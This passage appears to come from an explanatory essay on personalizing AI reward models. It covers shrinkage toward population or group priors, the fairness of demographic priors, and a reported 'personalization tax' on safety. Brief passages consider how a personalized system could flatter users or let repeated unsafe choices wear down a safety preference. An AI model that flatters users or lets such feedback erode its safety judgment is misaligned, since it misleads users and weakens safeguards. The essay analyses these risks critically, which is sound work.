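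This model assumes that people's tastes drift back toward the average. If their tastes change without drifting back, the best guess is still their last estimate, but it is less certain, so new comparisons should change it faster. Choosing between the two models requires data from the same people over months, which PRISM's original ratings can't provide.

### Shrinking toward a group's average

A developer who knows something about a person could shrink that person's estimate toward the average for similar people. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a medical example in which a measure of kidney function declines with age. It shrinks each person's score toward the value predicted for their age instead of the overall mean.

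This helps only if the group predicts the taste. On PRISM, even gender, the one reliable predictor Raj found, explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. For someone with no ratings, using the average for their gender would reduce the typical error in the offset from about 10.8 points to 10.7. If we treat gender as two equal groups, about 45% of people are on the opposite side of the overall average from their group, so the adjustment would go in the wrong direction for them.

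These results concern how people use a rating scale, not which answers they like. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for effects of annotators' characteristics in ratings of hateful or offensive text. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, no characteristic had a reliable effect of its own once the model included a random effect for each annotator. Maurer and colleagues suggest that an earlier study found demographic effects in one of these datasets because it had no such random effect. That dataset has about 13,000 ratings from 262 people, or about 50 each on average. Without a random effect, 50 ratings by one harsh rater can count as independent pieces of evidence about that person's group.

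They did find that some groups reacted differently to particular features. Hateful words, for example, affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. A group average may therefore be more useful for estimating a person's taste coefficient than their overall level. However, their prior pushes small effects toward zero, so the absence of a reliable effect doesn't show that groups are identical. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets.

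One can also object to group priors, however well they predict, because they can give a woman and a man different answers based on their sex even when the two have made exactly the same choices. The person who doesn't fit the group's average has to supply extra data to overcome a stereotype.

Leaving group membership out of the prior also treats people unequally. Suppose 10% of users have an average taste of 1 and the overall mean is 0. With a pooling weight of 0.2 on a person's own data, shrinkage toward the overall mean gives a typical member of this minority an estimate of 0.2, which mostly reflects what the majority wants. A mixture model avoids some of this without demographic labels, because it infers from a person's choices which group they resemble. Asking people directly what they want avoids more of it. Demographics predicted little on PRISM, so a developer would need strong evidence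 from their own users to justify a demographic prior.

### When following individuals weakens safety

Shrinkage can override what a person wants, but following each person closely can make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model trained for safety and reasoning, then trained it further on individual users' preferences. They tested the personalized models on RewardBench, which measures how well reward models judge chat, reasoning and safety. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the personalized models predicted users' preferences better but did substantially worse on safety and reasoning, by up to 20%. They call this loss a "personalization tax". Little changed on TL;DR, where annotators mostly agreed.

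Further training on narrow data may have overwritten things the original model had learned. That is a likelier explanation than users wanting unsafe answers, because none of the tastes that P-SOUPS simulates is about safety.

A population prior should limit this kind of damage. When a person's comparisons carry no information about a taste, partial pooling leaves its coefficient at the population average, unless correlations with other tastes move it. Dong and colleagues did not test a model with an explicit population distribution, so we don't know how much of the loss it would prevent.

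A prior offers less protection against someone who repeatedly chooses unsafe answers. Suppose the average person's coefficient for safety is 3, its between-person variance is 0.25, and each comparison offers a safe answer and an unsafe one that differ by one unit. After someone chooses the unsafe answer five times, their most probable coefficient is still 1.9, whereas a fit to their data alone would give −∞. But after 24 such choices it reaches zero, and further choices make it negative. If developers want a safeguard that no amount of feedback can remove, they have to fix the coefficient for everyone, which means setting its between-person variance to zero whatever the data suggest.

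### Why the pooling weight cannot decide whose preferences to follow

The pooling weight measures how well a person's data reveal their tastes, not whether a system should act on those tastes. If a user consistently prefers flattery to accurate criticism, and people vary widely in how much they like flattery, the weight on that user's own data will be close to 1. Another user may want careful medical information but choose erratically between answers that are too technical for them to judge, so the weight on their data will be low. These weights don't justify giving the first user flattery or the second user less careful information.

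The weight on a person's own estimate also depends on whom the developer recruited. Suppose that estimate has a sampling variance of 1. In a varied population with τ² = 1, its weight is 0.5. If the developer recruits from a narrower group with τ² = 0.25, the weight falls to 0.2, although the person and their data are the same. Recruiting similar people therefore makes the system adapt less to anyone who differs from them.

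Choosing to minimize the average squared error means counting an error for one person as much as an equal error for another, and leaving out effects on anyone else. Dong and colleagues worry that personalized systems could create filter bubbles and increase polarization, which could happen even if every individual estimate were exactly right. Developers can give more weight to errors that affect a vulnerable group, or refuse to personalize some kinds of answer, but they have to justify those decisions with reasons other than the variances.
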